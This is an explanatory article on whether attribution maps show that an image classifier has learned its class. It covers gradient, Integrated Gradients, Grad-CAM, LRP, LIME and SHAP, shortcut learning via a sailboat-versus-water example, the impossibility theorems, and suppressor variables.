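# Attribution maps as evidence that an image classifier has learned its class

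## What attribution maps show and what it means to learn a class

An attribution map overlays a photograph with scores, one per pixel or region, meant to show how much each part contributed to an image classifier's answer. Researchers also call it a saliency map or a heatmap. The maps came into wide use after 2013, for tasks ranging from debugging a network to showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. People also use them to check what a classifier has learned. If the bright part of the map falls on the object, they conclude that the classifier has learned what the object is.

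Two hypothetical classifiers both label a photograph of a sailboat on a lake "sailboat". The first gives a high score to any picture with a sail in it, while the second gives a high score to any picture with open water, because nearly all the sailboats in its training pictures were afloat. The sail is a defining feature, a visible part that helps make something a sailboat. Water is a context feature, which often appears with sailboats but is not part of one. The water rule is also a shortcut, a decision rule based on a correlation between feature and label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Researchers found a similar rule in boat classifiers for Pascal VOC, a standard photo collection. The two classifiers do equally well on ordinary test photographs, but an attribution map, if it works, should show that they rely on different features.

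### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network of the kind that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took apart, each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero, an operation called ReLU. Early layers in their network responded to corners and edges, later ones to dog faces and then to whole objects. The last layers boil all this down to one score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

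$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Training adjusts the filters until the right label gets a high probability. It can reinforce any feature that lowers the error, whether that is a boat's sails or the water around it.

Generalisation means accuracy on pictures not used in training. Researchers usually measure it on pictures held back from the same collection, which share that collection's quirks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-back posts, partly by relying on header words like "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A test on posts with the same headers could never expose the problem. Exposing such a problem requires a distribution shift, a difference between training and test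 data, such as testing on boats on trailers after training on boats at sea.

Average accuracy can hide the same weakness when the test set contains only a few of the pictures that expose it. Suppose the test set has 1,000 sailboats, 900 afloat and 100 on trailers with their sails up. The water classifier gets all 900 right and all 100 wrong, while the sail classifier misses one in ten of each group. Both score 90% on average. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of pictures the model handles worst, is 90% for the sail classifier and zero for the water classifier.

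### How the maps are made

The simplest map shows how steeply the class score reacts to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, so that the weights give the importance directly. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one picture $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

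$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This map, called the input gradient, shows the size of $w$ at each pixel and takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. It measures sensitivity, which is not quite the same as evidence. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The dog's pixels get scores in the map for "cat" because removing the dog lowers the dog's probability and so raises the cat's.

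Gradients also vanish wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is plainly what brought the output to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline picture $x'$, typically all black, fades in the real picture $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way. If $b_t = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$ is the blend of the two pictures at stage $t$ of the fade, pixel $i$ gets

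$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{b_t} dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so $x$ gets $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole rise. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. But a pixel that matches the baseline has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so it scores 0 however the network uses it. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, on a photograph of a black beetle, a black baseline left the centre of the beetle blank and highlighted the bright background.

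Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, took the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps $A^k$ each record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. They weighted every feature map by its average gradient over the $Z$ positions of the grid and summed:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

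The resulting map shows where the patterns that raise the class score occur, and the ReLU removes whatever lowers it. The map is coarse. In the networks used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched to cover the photograph, so the edge of a sail and the sky next to it can easily share a cell.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a sum of money to hand back down the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required that each layer's relevance add up to the same total, the score itself. In their basic rule, unit $k$ pays each unit $i$ below it in proportion to what $i$ had sent up, its activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

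$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pixels with positive relevance are evidence for the class and pixels with negative relevance are evidence against it. More than one propagation rule keeps the total relevance constant, so two LRP maps of the same picture can differ.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photograph and recorded the output at each position; the score of a patch $p$ is

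$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

Attribution maps were meant to show whether a network was using the object or its surroundings. In one case, a network's prediction changed from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball" when the dog's face was covered and the ball beside it was left visible.

LIME and SHAP are surrogate methods, which fit a simple sum to the classifier's behaviour around one picture. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues cut the picture into patches of similar pixels, greyed out random selections of them, and ran the classifier on each altered picture $z$. They then looked for the weighted sum $g$ that best reproduced the results:

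$$\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ lists which patches are on or off, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to pictures closer to the original. The full version also penalises sums with too many terms. The weights in $g$ become the map. This kind of surrogate cannot explain some behaviour. "Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", which no set of patches can account for.

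Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players. Let $v(S)$ be the expected score when only the parts in $S$ are known, out of $M$ parts in all. Then part $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

which is the change that $i$ makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the parts could arrive.

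### A classifier with two features

Suppose the score is 2 × sail + 1 × water, and both features are present with value 1. The gradient is 2 for the sail and 1 for the water. Removing the sail lowers the score by 2, and removing the water lowers it by 1. The sail's share of the attribution is therefore two thirds. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, the basic LRP rule and an exact LIME fit also give 2 and 1, as does SHAP if "absent" means zero.

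SHAP need not mean that, however. For a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee derived the score $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the weight times the feature's distance from its average. If half of all pictures contain a sail and nine tenths contain water, the sail gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the water gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the sail's share is 91%. If the two frequencies are swapped, the sail gets 0.2 and the water gets 0.5, so the sail's share is 29%. The share changes because the averages do, even though the classifier and the photograph stay the same.

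The agreement among the other methods also depends on the score being a simple sum. If the classifier instead needs both features, with score = min(sail, water), the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to show how Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differ. The table extends the comparison to other methods, with a sail strength of 1, a water strength of 3, and zero for "absent" throughout. It omits Grad-CAM because the toy classifier has no grid of feature maps. The LRP row assumes a ReLU network without constant terms. In such a network, the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient times input, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026).

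| Method | What the score measures | Sail | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Reaction of the class score to a small change in the feature | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Part in the rise from the baseline to the picture | 1 | 0 |
| LRP | Part of the score handed back through the connections | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Drop when this feature alone disappears | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | Weight in the best-fitting simple sum | ½ | ½ |
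| SHAP | Average change on adding the feature | ½ | ½ |

These numbers are all correct. Water scores zero by the gradient because the image contains more water than a high class score requires, so a small change in the water doesn't affect that score. It scores 1 by occlusion because removing the water makes the class score collapse.

Attribution methods disagree in the same way on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labelled a photograph of a dog next to a book "greyhound". The gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on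 10 architectures and found no earlier method reliable across all families of vision transformer.

### Attention weights

People often say that a classifier "attends to the sail", and in a vision transformer the phrase has a technical sense that invites confusion. A standard transformer of this kind cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra token, the class token, from which it computes the answer. In every layer each token takes in a blend of all the tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the blend. Plotting the class token's weights over the patches gives something that looks just like an attribution map. A common refinement, attention rollout, combines the layers. With $A_L$ for the attention weights of layer $L$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability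 Transfer?*, write it as

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}$$

The rollout formula contains no class score, so an image's rollout map is the same for "sailboat" as for "lighthouse". A large weight means that much of a patch's token enters the blend, but this could either raise or lower the sailboat score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as lacking a theoretical justification and lists newer methods that add gradients to make the map specific to a class.

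Most of the direct evidence on attention comes from older text classifiers. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. According to the summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the weights often failed to correlate with the gradients, and a completely different set of weights could often yield the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights directly and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Other researchers replied that this does not rule out attention as an explanation in every case. The text classifiers mostly had a single attention step, so these findings are a reason for caution about attention in vision transformers but don't measure how well it explains their predictions.

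### Scoring a map against an outline

To compare many maps, researchers check them against hand-drawn outlines of the object. The pointing game, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the brightest point of each map, which is a hit if it lies on the object and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits. *There and Back Again* (2020) allowed a margin of 15 pixels and averaged the accuracy over classes. A map that peaks on a boat's sail counts as a hit even if nearly everything else it highlights is water, which helps explain why *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) adopted a stricter version that counts every point above a threshold.

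Intersection over union requires a cut-off that turns the map into a region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The score is the area that the region and the outline share, divided by the area they cover together. Two regions of 100 pixels each that overlap in 50 score 50/150, or one third.

The share of attribution inside the outline $R$ keeps the scores themselves, here with negative values set to zero:

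$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This measure, the "two thirds on the sail" of the toy example, depends on how much of the picture the outline takes up. If a box around the boat fills 60% of the frame, a map with the same score everywhere gets 0.6. Nishankar and colleagues found a related problem when they tested 13 methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best on most of the networks when boxes marked the objects, but scoring against exact pixel masks showed that their lead was largely due to the boxes being too easy to hit.

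All of these measures test whether a map is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person would point to. A map is faithful if it matches the model's reliance on each feature, which is how much the output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. A map can have either property without the other. For the water classifier, a map that highlights the lake is faithful but implausible, and a map that highlights the sail is plausible but unfaithful. Even so, papers sometimes present plausibility as a merit in itself. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares its own map of a ship with a transformer's attention map, which also covers swaths of sea. Its own map keeps the ship and drops the waves, and the paper counts this better fit with human intuition in favour of its method. It also reports that the network still recognised the ship from the highlighted part alone, with a confidence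 of 0.81. This is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the sea also added to the score.

A map that puts most of its attribution outside the object's outline is just as hard to interpret. If most of the attribution for the lake photograph falls on the water, the classifier may be using the water, or the map may be highlighting something the classifier doesn't rely on. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring maps by the share of attribution inside a box around the object, but decided against it. Their map for a picture of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, and they acknowledged that the leaf might have contributed to the prediction. They could find no empirical test that distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they used axioms to justify their own method.

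## The argument from a highlighted sail to a learned class

One of the better cases for reading a learned class off a map concerns ships. Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, trained a second network to cover as much of each picture as possible while leaving a classifier's answer unchanged. For a picture $x$, this network produces a mask $A$ with a value for every pixel between 0 (keep it) and 1 (replace it). The replacement $\eta$ is another picture drawn at random from the training set, so the classifier $F$ receives the blend

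$$\tilde{x} = A\cdot\eta + (1-A)\cdot x$$

The mask network is trained to keep $F(\tilde{x})$ close to $F(x)$, with a bonus term for covering more of the image. The part left uncovered should then be what the classifier needs.

The classifier sorted images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The masks tended to keep the tail feathers of birds and the hulls and masts of ships. They kept the legs of both horses and deer, but the masks for the two animals differed around the heads and antlers. Grimm and colleagues concluded that the classifier probably "learns a canonical representation of each class".

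It is reasonable to conclude from the masks that the classifier has learned its classes. The masks come from altering the pictures and recording the effect on the output, and they kept the same parts in different pictures of a class. For two kinds of animal that look alike, the masks differed roughly where the animals do. If the classifier had recognised ships by the sea around them, the masks should have kept the sea.

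Papers from 2026 still make this inference, often from less evidence. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for 16 scans. In the cancer cases, the highlighted area lies mostly on the central prostate and pelvis, and the paper counts this as support for the hypothesis that the model learned clinically relevant features rather than spurious ones. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) shows maps for four diseased leaves, all centred on the lesions, and describes them as "confirming" that the classifier relies on relevant features. *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) reports that its maps rarely highlighted hair or background, and more cautiously calls this "plausibility evidence, not clinical proof".

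### Five steps

Applied to the sailboat, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. The map is faithful, so the classifier relies on the region that the map highlights.
2. The classifier uses that region as a sail, and not merely for its colour, texture or edge.
3. The sail is a defining feature of sailboats.
4. The same holds across the class, not just in the photograph on display.
5. Reliance on defining features survives the distribution shift in question, so the classifier will recognise sailboats in the new pictures.

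The conclusion depends on all five steps. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test removes the highlighted part of the image and measures how far the score drops. Another removes everything else and checks whether the score stays high. Suppose a classifier's score is max(sail, water), so that either feature is enough by itself. A map that highlights the sail passes the second test perfectly, because the sail alone keeps the score at its full value, but it fails the first completely, because the water keeps the score from dropping when the sail is removed.

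The masks of Grimm and colleagues work like the test that removes everything else, and the bonus for covering pixels makes them more misleading. A sail usually takes up less of the picture than a lake, so the best-scoring mask for this classifier would keep the sail and cover the lake. The classifier would then appear to have learned sails, although it would also label an empty lake "sailboat". Some maps may depend little on the classifier. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that maps highlighted a watermark whether or not the model had learned from it.

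An attribution map gives only a location, so it can't show whether the classifier recognises the highlighted region as a sail. The sail's colour, weave and outline all occupy the same pixels. A detector for large white triangles would also produce a map on the sail, but it would miss a red spinnaker and might accept a tent. A detector for any tall bright edge against the sky would highlight the sail too, and might accept a church spire. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, a mast is little more than a thin vertical line, and a flagpole would look the same. Separating these possibilities requires recolouring the sail, or changing its texture while keeping its outline, and measuring how the score changes.

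The sail is a defining feature of a sailboat, but a visible sail is neither necessary nor sufficient to identify one in a photograph. A sailboat may have its sails lowered, and a windsurfing board also has a sail. A classifier that relies only on the sail will miss most of the sailboats in a marina. The hull, mast and rigging matter too, so a map with all its attribution on the sail suggests, if anything, that the classifier has learned only part of the class.

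A similar problem is easier to overlook in medical images. A map that highlights the prostate is evidence that the classifier uses the right organ, but not that it responds to tumours, because healthy scans show a prostate too.

*A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) prints one Grad-CAM map, for a leaf that the classifier correctly identified as having downy mildew, with 92.9% probability, and warns that a single example cannot establish what the classifier does across the test set. A few more examples don't help much. If a classifier relies on the water rather than the sail in one picture out of ten, the chance that no map shows this is 66% with four randomly chosen maps and 19% with sixteen, and it takes 29 maps to bring it below 5%.

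Those figures assume a random draw, but people don't usually choose pictures for a paper at random. The 16 prostate scans were the eight cancer cases with the highest predicted probability of cancer and the eight normal cases with the lowest. A shortcut would probably cause errors on other pictures, where it and the defining features indicate different classes. For the sailboat classifier, the relevant maps are those of boats on trailers and of lakes without boats.

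A classifier can rely on the right feature and still fail to detect it in a new kind of picture. For example, it may recognise sails partly by the fine texture of the cloth, which is missing from a blurred photograph or a line drawing. Grimm and colleagues found something similar with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on small digits placed at random positions in a larger frame, but never in the bottom right corner. In their digit experiments, the masks highlighted a blob around each digit, as one would want. Accuracy still fell when they tested this classifier on digits in that corner.

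The masks did contain a clue to the failure. Besides the blob on the digit, they showed a faint grid across the background, which Grimm and colleagues interpreted as the means by which the network first locates a digit. The grid was missing from the bottom right corner. This gap was useful for predicting the failure, but the blob, which is the part that corresponds to the highlighted sail, was not.

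Conversely, the water classifier will do well on new photographs if they all show boats afloat. Whether reliance on the sail matters depends on how the new photographs differ from the training photographs.

### What one map is worth

Despite these gaps, a map that highlights the sail is still some evidence. How strong that evidence is depends mostly on how often such maps appear when the model does *not* rely on the sail.

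Take some made-up figures. Before seeing any map, an observer gives even odds that the model relies on the sail. If it does, a map on the sail appears with probability 0.9. If it does not, such a map still appears with probability 0.6, perhaps because sails are large, bright and near the middle of the photograph. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{relies}\mid\text{map on sail}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.6} = 0.6$$

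The map has raised the observer's confidence only from 50% to 60%, even though it looks so convincing. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same map would have raised it to 90%.

| False-alarm rate (illustrative) | Belief after a map on the sail | Belief after a map elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, a map that highlights something other than the sail is more informative than one that highlights the sail. It lowers the observer's probability that the model relies on the sail from 50% to 20%, because a model that does rely on it rarely produces such a map. The last row describes a method that highlights sails regardless of the model. Its maps would carry no information about reliance, even if they looked excellent in every paper.

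Looking at more maps helps only if their errors are independent. Five independent maps on the sail, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.6, would raise the observer's confidence to about 88%. But if the false alarms occur because the method tends to highlight bright objects, the fifth photograph of a bright sail will trigger the same false alarm as the first, and the observer's confidence should stay close to 60%.

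### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that there can be no mathematical guarantee of a low false-alarm rate for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, unless the user knows a good deal more about the model.

They treat reading a map like a medical test. Its sensitivity is the chance of answering "the model depends on this feature" when it does, and its specificity is the chance of answering "it doesn't" when it doesn't. In the example above, these are 0.9 and 0.4. Someone who ignores the map and says "depends" nine times out of ten also gets a sensitivity of 0.9, but a specificity of only 0.1. The two add up to 1 for any such guesser, so the example's sum of 1.3 means that reading the map beats guessing by 0.3.

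The theorems cover methods with two properties. One is completeness, as in Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may be a whole set of pictures whose outputs are averaged. The other is linearity: whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. Both sound like virtues, and developers advertise them as such. Together, however, they fix the score of feature $j$ in any model of that additive kind:

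$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,[f_j(X_j)]$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's function, $x_j$ is the feature's value in the picture, and $X_j$ is its value under the baseline. The score depends on $f_j(x_j)$ and on the average of $f_j(X_j)$ over the baseline, but not on how $f_j$ behaves near $x_j$.

Say the amount of water in the photograph is 1 and the baseline has none. Three models differ only in their response to water:

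- The output of model A ignores water altogether.
- The output of model B falls from 0 to −1 as the water rises to one half, then climbs back to 0 at 1 and continues upward.
- The output of model C climbs from 0 to 1 by the time the water reaches one half, then stays flat.

Water gets a score of 0 in models A and B, but draining a tenth of it leaves A's output unchanged and lowers B's by 0.2. In model C, water gets a score of 1, yet draining a tenth has no effect on the output. The score therefore doesn't show whether a modest change in the water would change the output.

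The general theorem makes two assumptions. Features must be able to vary continuously around the picture, with a baseline that includes values outside the range of interest, which an all-black baseline usually does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Networks built from ReLU units meet this condition at moderate sizes. Bilodeau and colleagues then show that for any behaviour near the picture and any score whatever, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that score. It follows that, for every way of reading the scores,

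$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing. One corollary concerns shortcuts directly: the scores cannot guarantee a better-than-chance answer to whether the output is sensitive to, say, the pixels of a watermark.

This is a worst-case result, in which sensitivity and specificity refer to the least favourable models in the class, and training may seldom produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated this objection. They proved that for a family of very simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of change between a quarter and half of the time with suitable baselines.

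They also tested real networks, training ten on each of three image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They asked whether attribution scores could identify the pixels that changed the output unusually strongly when altered. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture) all did about as well as guessing. On tables of data, such as credit records, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better.

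The image result weakens the sailboat argument less than it may appear to, because the test treated single pixels as features and a sail covers many pixels. A method could rank individual pixels no better than chance and still put most of its attribution on the right object. The theorem still counts against the argument because it extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment doesn't show how well the maps do for whole regions.

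The theorems still allow attribution methods to work in some cases. The plain gradient always gives the right answer for very small changes to a feature, and all of the usual methods recover a model that is a weighted sum. Occlusion lacks completeness, since it gave 1 to each feature for the score min(sail, water) although the total was only 1. The theorem does not cover occlusion or other methods that lack completeness, but they may still fail.

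The remaining option is to skip the map and query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, and the question is whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ or more when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

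For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and $L = 1$, five queries give 92% sensitivity. The number of queries needed rises sharply when features can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels require about 20,000 queries for over 90% sensitivity.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what else a reader needs to know about a model for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other examples beyond what the prediction itself already reveals. If the model is known to be a straight line, its value and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. But if the line can also have a wiggle too small to affect any prediction noticeably, the gradient at that point can take almost any value and gives no information about the model's behaviour elsewhere.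 The gradient becomes informative again if something limits how quickly it can change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that can be arbitrarily deep, but becomes informative if their depth is limited.

Günther and colleagues proved this for tabular data and left image classifiers to future work. They note that networks trained to resist small disturbances, whose outputs vary more smoothly, often have gradients that people can interpret. The first step of the sailboat argument has therefore been neither proved nor disproved in general. Experiments are needed to find out whether maps are faithful for the classifiers that people actually train.

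### A feature that helps without being informative

A map can be entirely faithful and still mislead its reader. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a sailboat and −1 for no sailboat, and let $d$ be the brightness of the day. The classifier has two inputs. The patch where the sail would be has brightness $x_1 = y + d$, and a patch of sky has brightness $x_2 = d$. The model subtracts one from the other:

$$f = x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y$$

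The classifier is always right. On a day with $d = 3$, the sail patch measures 4 with a boat and 2 without one, while the sky patch measures 3 in both cases. The gradient is 1 for the sail patch and −1 for the sky patch, so the two get equally large scores even though only the sail patch depends on whether there is a boat.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor. It carries no information about the class by itself, but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. If $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, guessing from the sail patch alone succeeds 63% of the time, from the sky patch alone 50%, and from both 100%. The suppressor can get the larger score. If the sky patch registers only half the light, the model has to double the sky's weight, which makes the gradient on the sky twice that on the sail. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in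 *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used the same subtraction to argue that a gradient shows how to extract the signal, not what the signal is.

There are two ways to judge a map that highlights the sky. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, set them side by side. The features that influence the model are $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the only feature related to the label is $x_1$. They argued that a method should call a feature important only if it is related to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, refer to this requirement as the statistical association property. With $e_j$ for the score of feature $j$, it reads

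$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

where the right-hand side means that $x_j$ and $y$ are statistically dependent. For a slightly more general version of the example, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores by hand and found that most popular methods lack the property, among them the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. Removal tests don't expose the problem. Replace the sky patch with one from another day, and the output becomes $y + d - d'$, which is often wrong, so the test also counts the sky as important.

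If a faithful map is one that matches the model's reliance, this map is faithful. When $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ is held fixed, the output changes by the same amount. Haufe and colleagues reply that the two patches don't vary separately in the real world. Both get brighter when the day does, and the output doesn't change, so it is odd to say that the model bases its decision on the sky. The map is misleading for anyone who wants to know which parts of a photograph distinguish sailboats from other things.

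Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of Shapley values, one that follows the model and one that follows the correlations in the data. They think the choice between them should depend on the purpose. Loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default got much better advice from the version that followed the model. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a response to a drug, the version that followed the data found more of them.

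Attribution methods that follow the data can mislead someone checking a classifier, though. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index, and the data-following method still assigned importance to body mass index because it correlates with features the model does use. Such a method could also highlight the water for a classifier that uses only the sail, because sails and water appear together in photographs. Someone checking the classifier could then wrongly conclude that it relies on the water.

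The remedy that Haufe and colleagues favour has the same weakness. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the sail patch scores 1 and the sky scores 0, as they would want, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adapts the idea to models that are not weighted sums. But the water would also covary with the output of a classifier that used only the sail. The older methods are better suited to finding out what a particular classifier relies on, even if their results need more careful interpretation.

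Requiring each feature to be informative by itself is also too strict for images. Suppose the sail and the background are each equally likely to be light or dark, and a sailboat is present exactly when the two differ. Together they determine the label, even though neither gives any information about it alone. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, make the same point with a product of two features and conclude that one has to consider features jointly, with knowledge of what causes what.

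Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who ate breakfast despite being told to fast. A large breakfast can account for high blood sugar without diabetes, so ordinary Shapley values count the carbohydrates eaten as evidence against diabetes. Their corrected version gives breakfast a score of zero, but it requires a causal diagram, which is easy to draw for a blood test but much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

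This complicates using maps to find shortcuts. When a map highlights the water, the classifier may be counting water as evidence for a boat, or it may be using the water to correct for glare on the sail. Haufe and colleagues list lighting, weather and objects in front of the target as possible suppressors in photographs. Retraining the classifier to ignore the water could therefore make it worse. The correction can also fail, as at an indoor boat show where separate lamps light the boat and the wall behind it. There, the background no longer indicates the light on the sail, and subtracting it adds noise.

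### Three questions that experiments ask

Haufe and colleagues observe that a regulator, a doctor and a developer may want different things from the same attribution scores, and that no current method serves them all. Experiments on attribution maps also address different questions, and it is easy to mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

Some experiments test whether an attribution map correctly shows which features the model relies on. The experimenter has to know independently which features those are, for instance by planting one that the model must use. The test works the same way whether the planted feature is a sail or a smudge in the corner.

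Others ask whether the model relies on the features that define the class. They can test this without a map by removing the sail from the photograph, leaving the rest unchanged, and recording how the score changes. The result for one classifier is weak evidence about another, since two networks trained on different photographs of boats may rely on different features.

A third group of experiments tests whether the location of attribution predicts generalisation. For each of a range of models, researchers need to measure how much attribution falls on the object and how accurately the model classifies pictures from a different source. Viviano and colleagues (2019) made a comparison of this sort on medical images. Location could predict generalisation even if individual maps are a poor guide to what a model relies on, because better training might improve both the maps and the accuracy. It could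 also fail to predict generalisation when every map is faithful, if the models all use the sail and differ only in how well they detect one in a blurred photograph.

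## Attribution maps of trained classifiers that landed on the background

The water classifier has a real counterpart. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare two models on Pascal VOC, a benchmark whose 2007 edition has 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested the same two models further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

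One model was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. It describes small patches of a greyscale version of the picture by their edges and summarises how they differ from 256 typical patches. It does this separately for the whole picture, three strips and four quarters, then takes a weighted sum of the values in all the summaries, so a texture at the bottom of the frame can get a different weight from the same texture at the top.

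### Boats and horses

On boats, the Fisher vector model reached an average precision of 70.9% and the network 77.2%. (Average precision is 100% if every boat picture scores higher than every picture without a boat.) Despite these similar scores, the maps suggested that the two had not learned boats equally well. The network's relevance fell mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector model's fell mostly on the water at the bottom of the picture. Maps averaged over many boat pictures showed the same difference.

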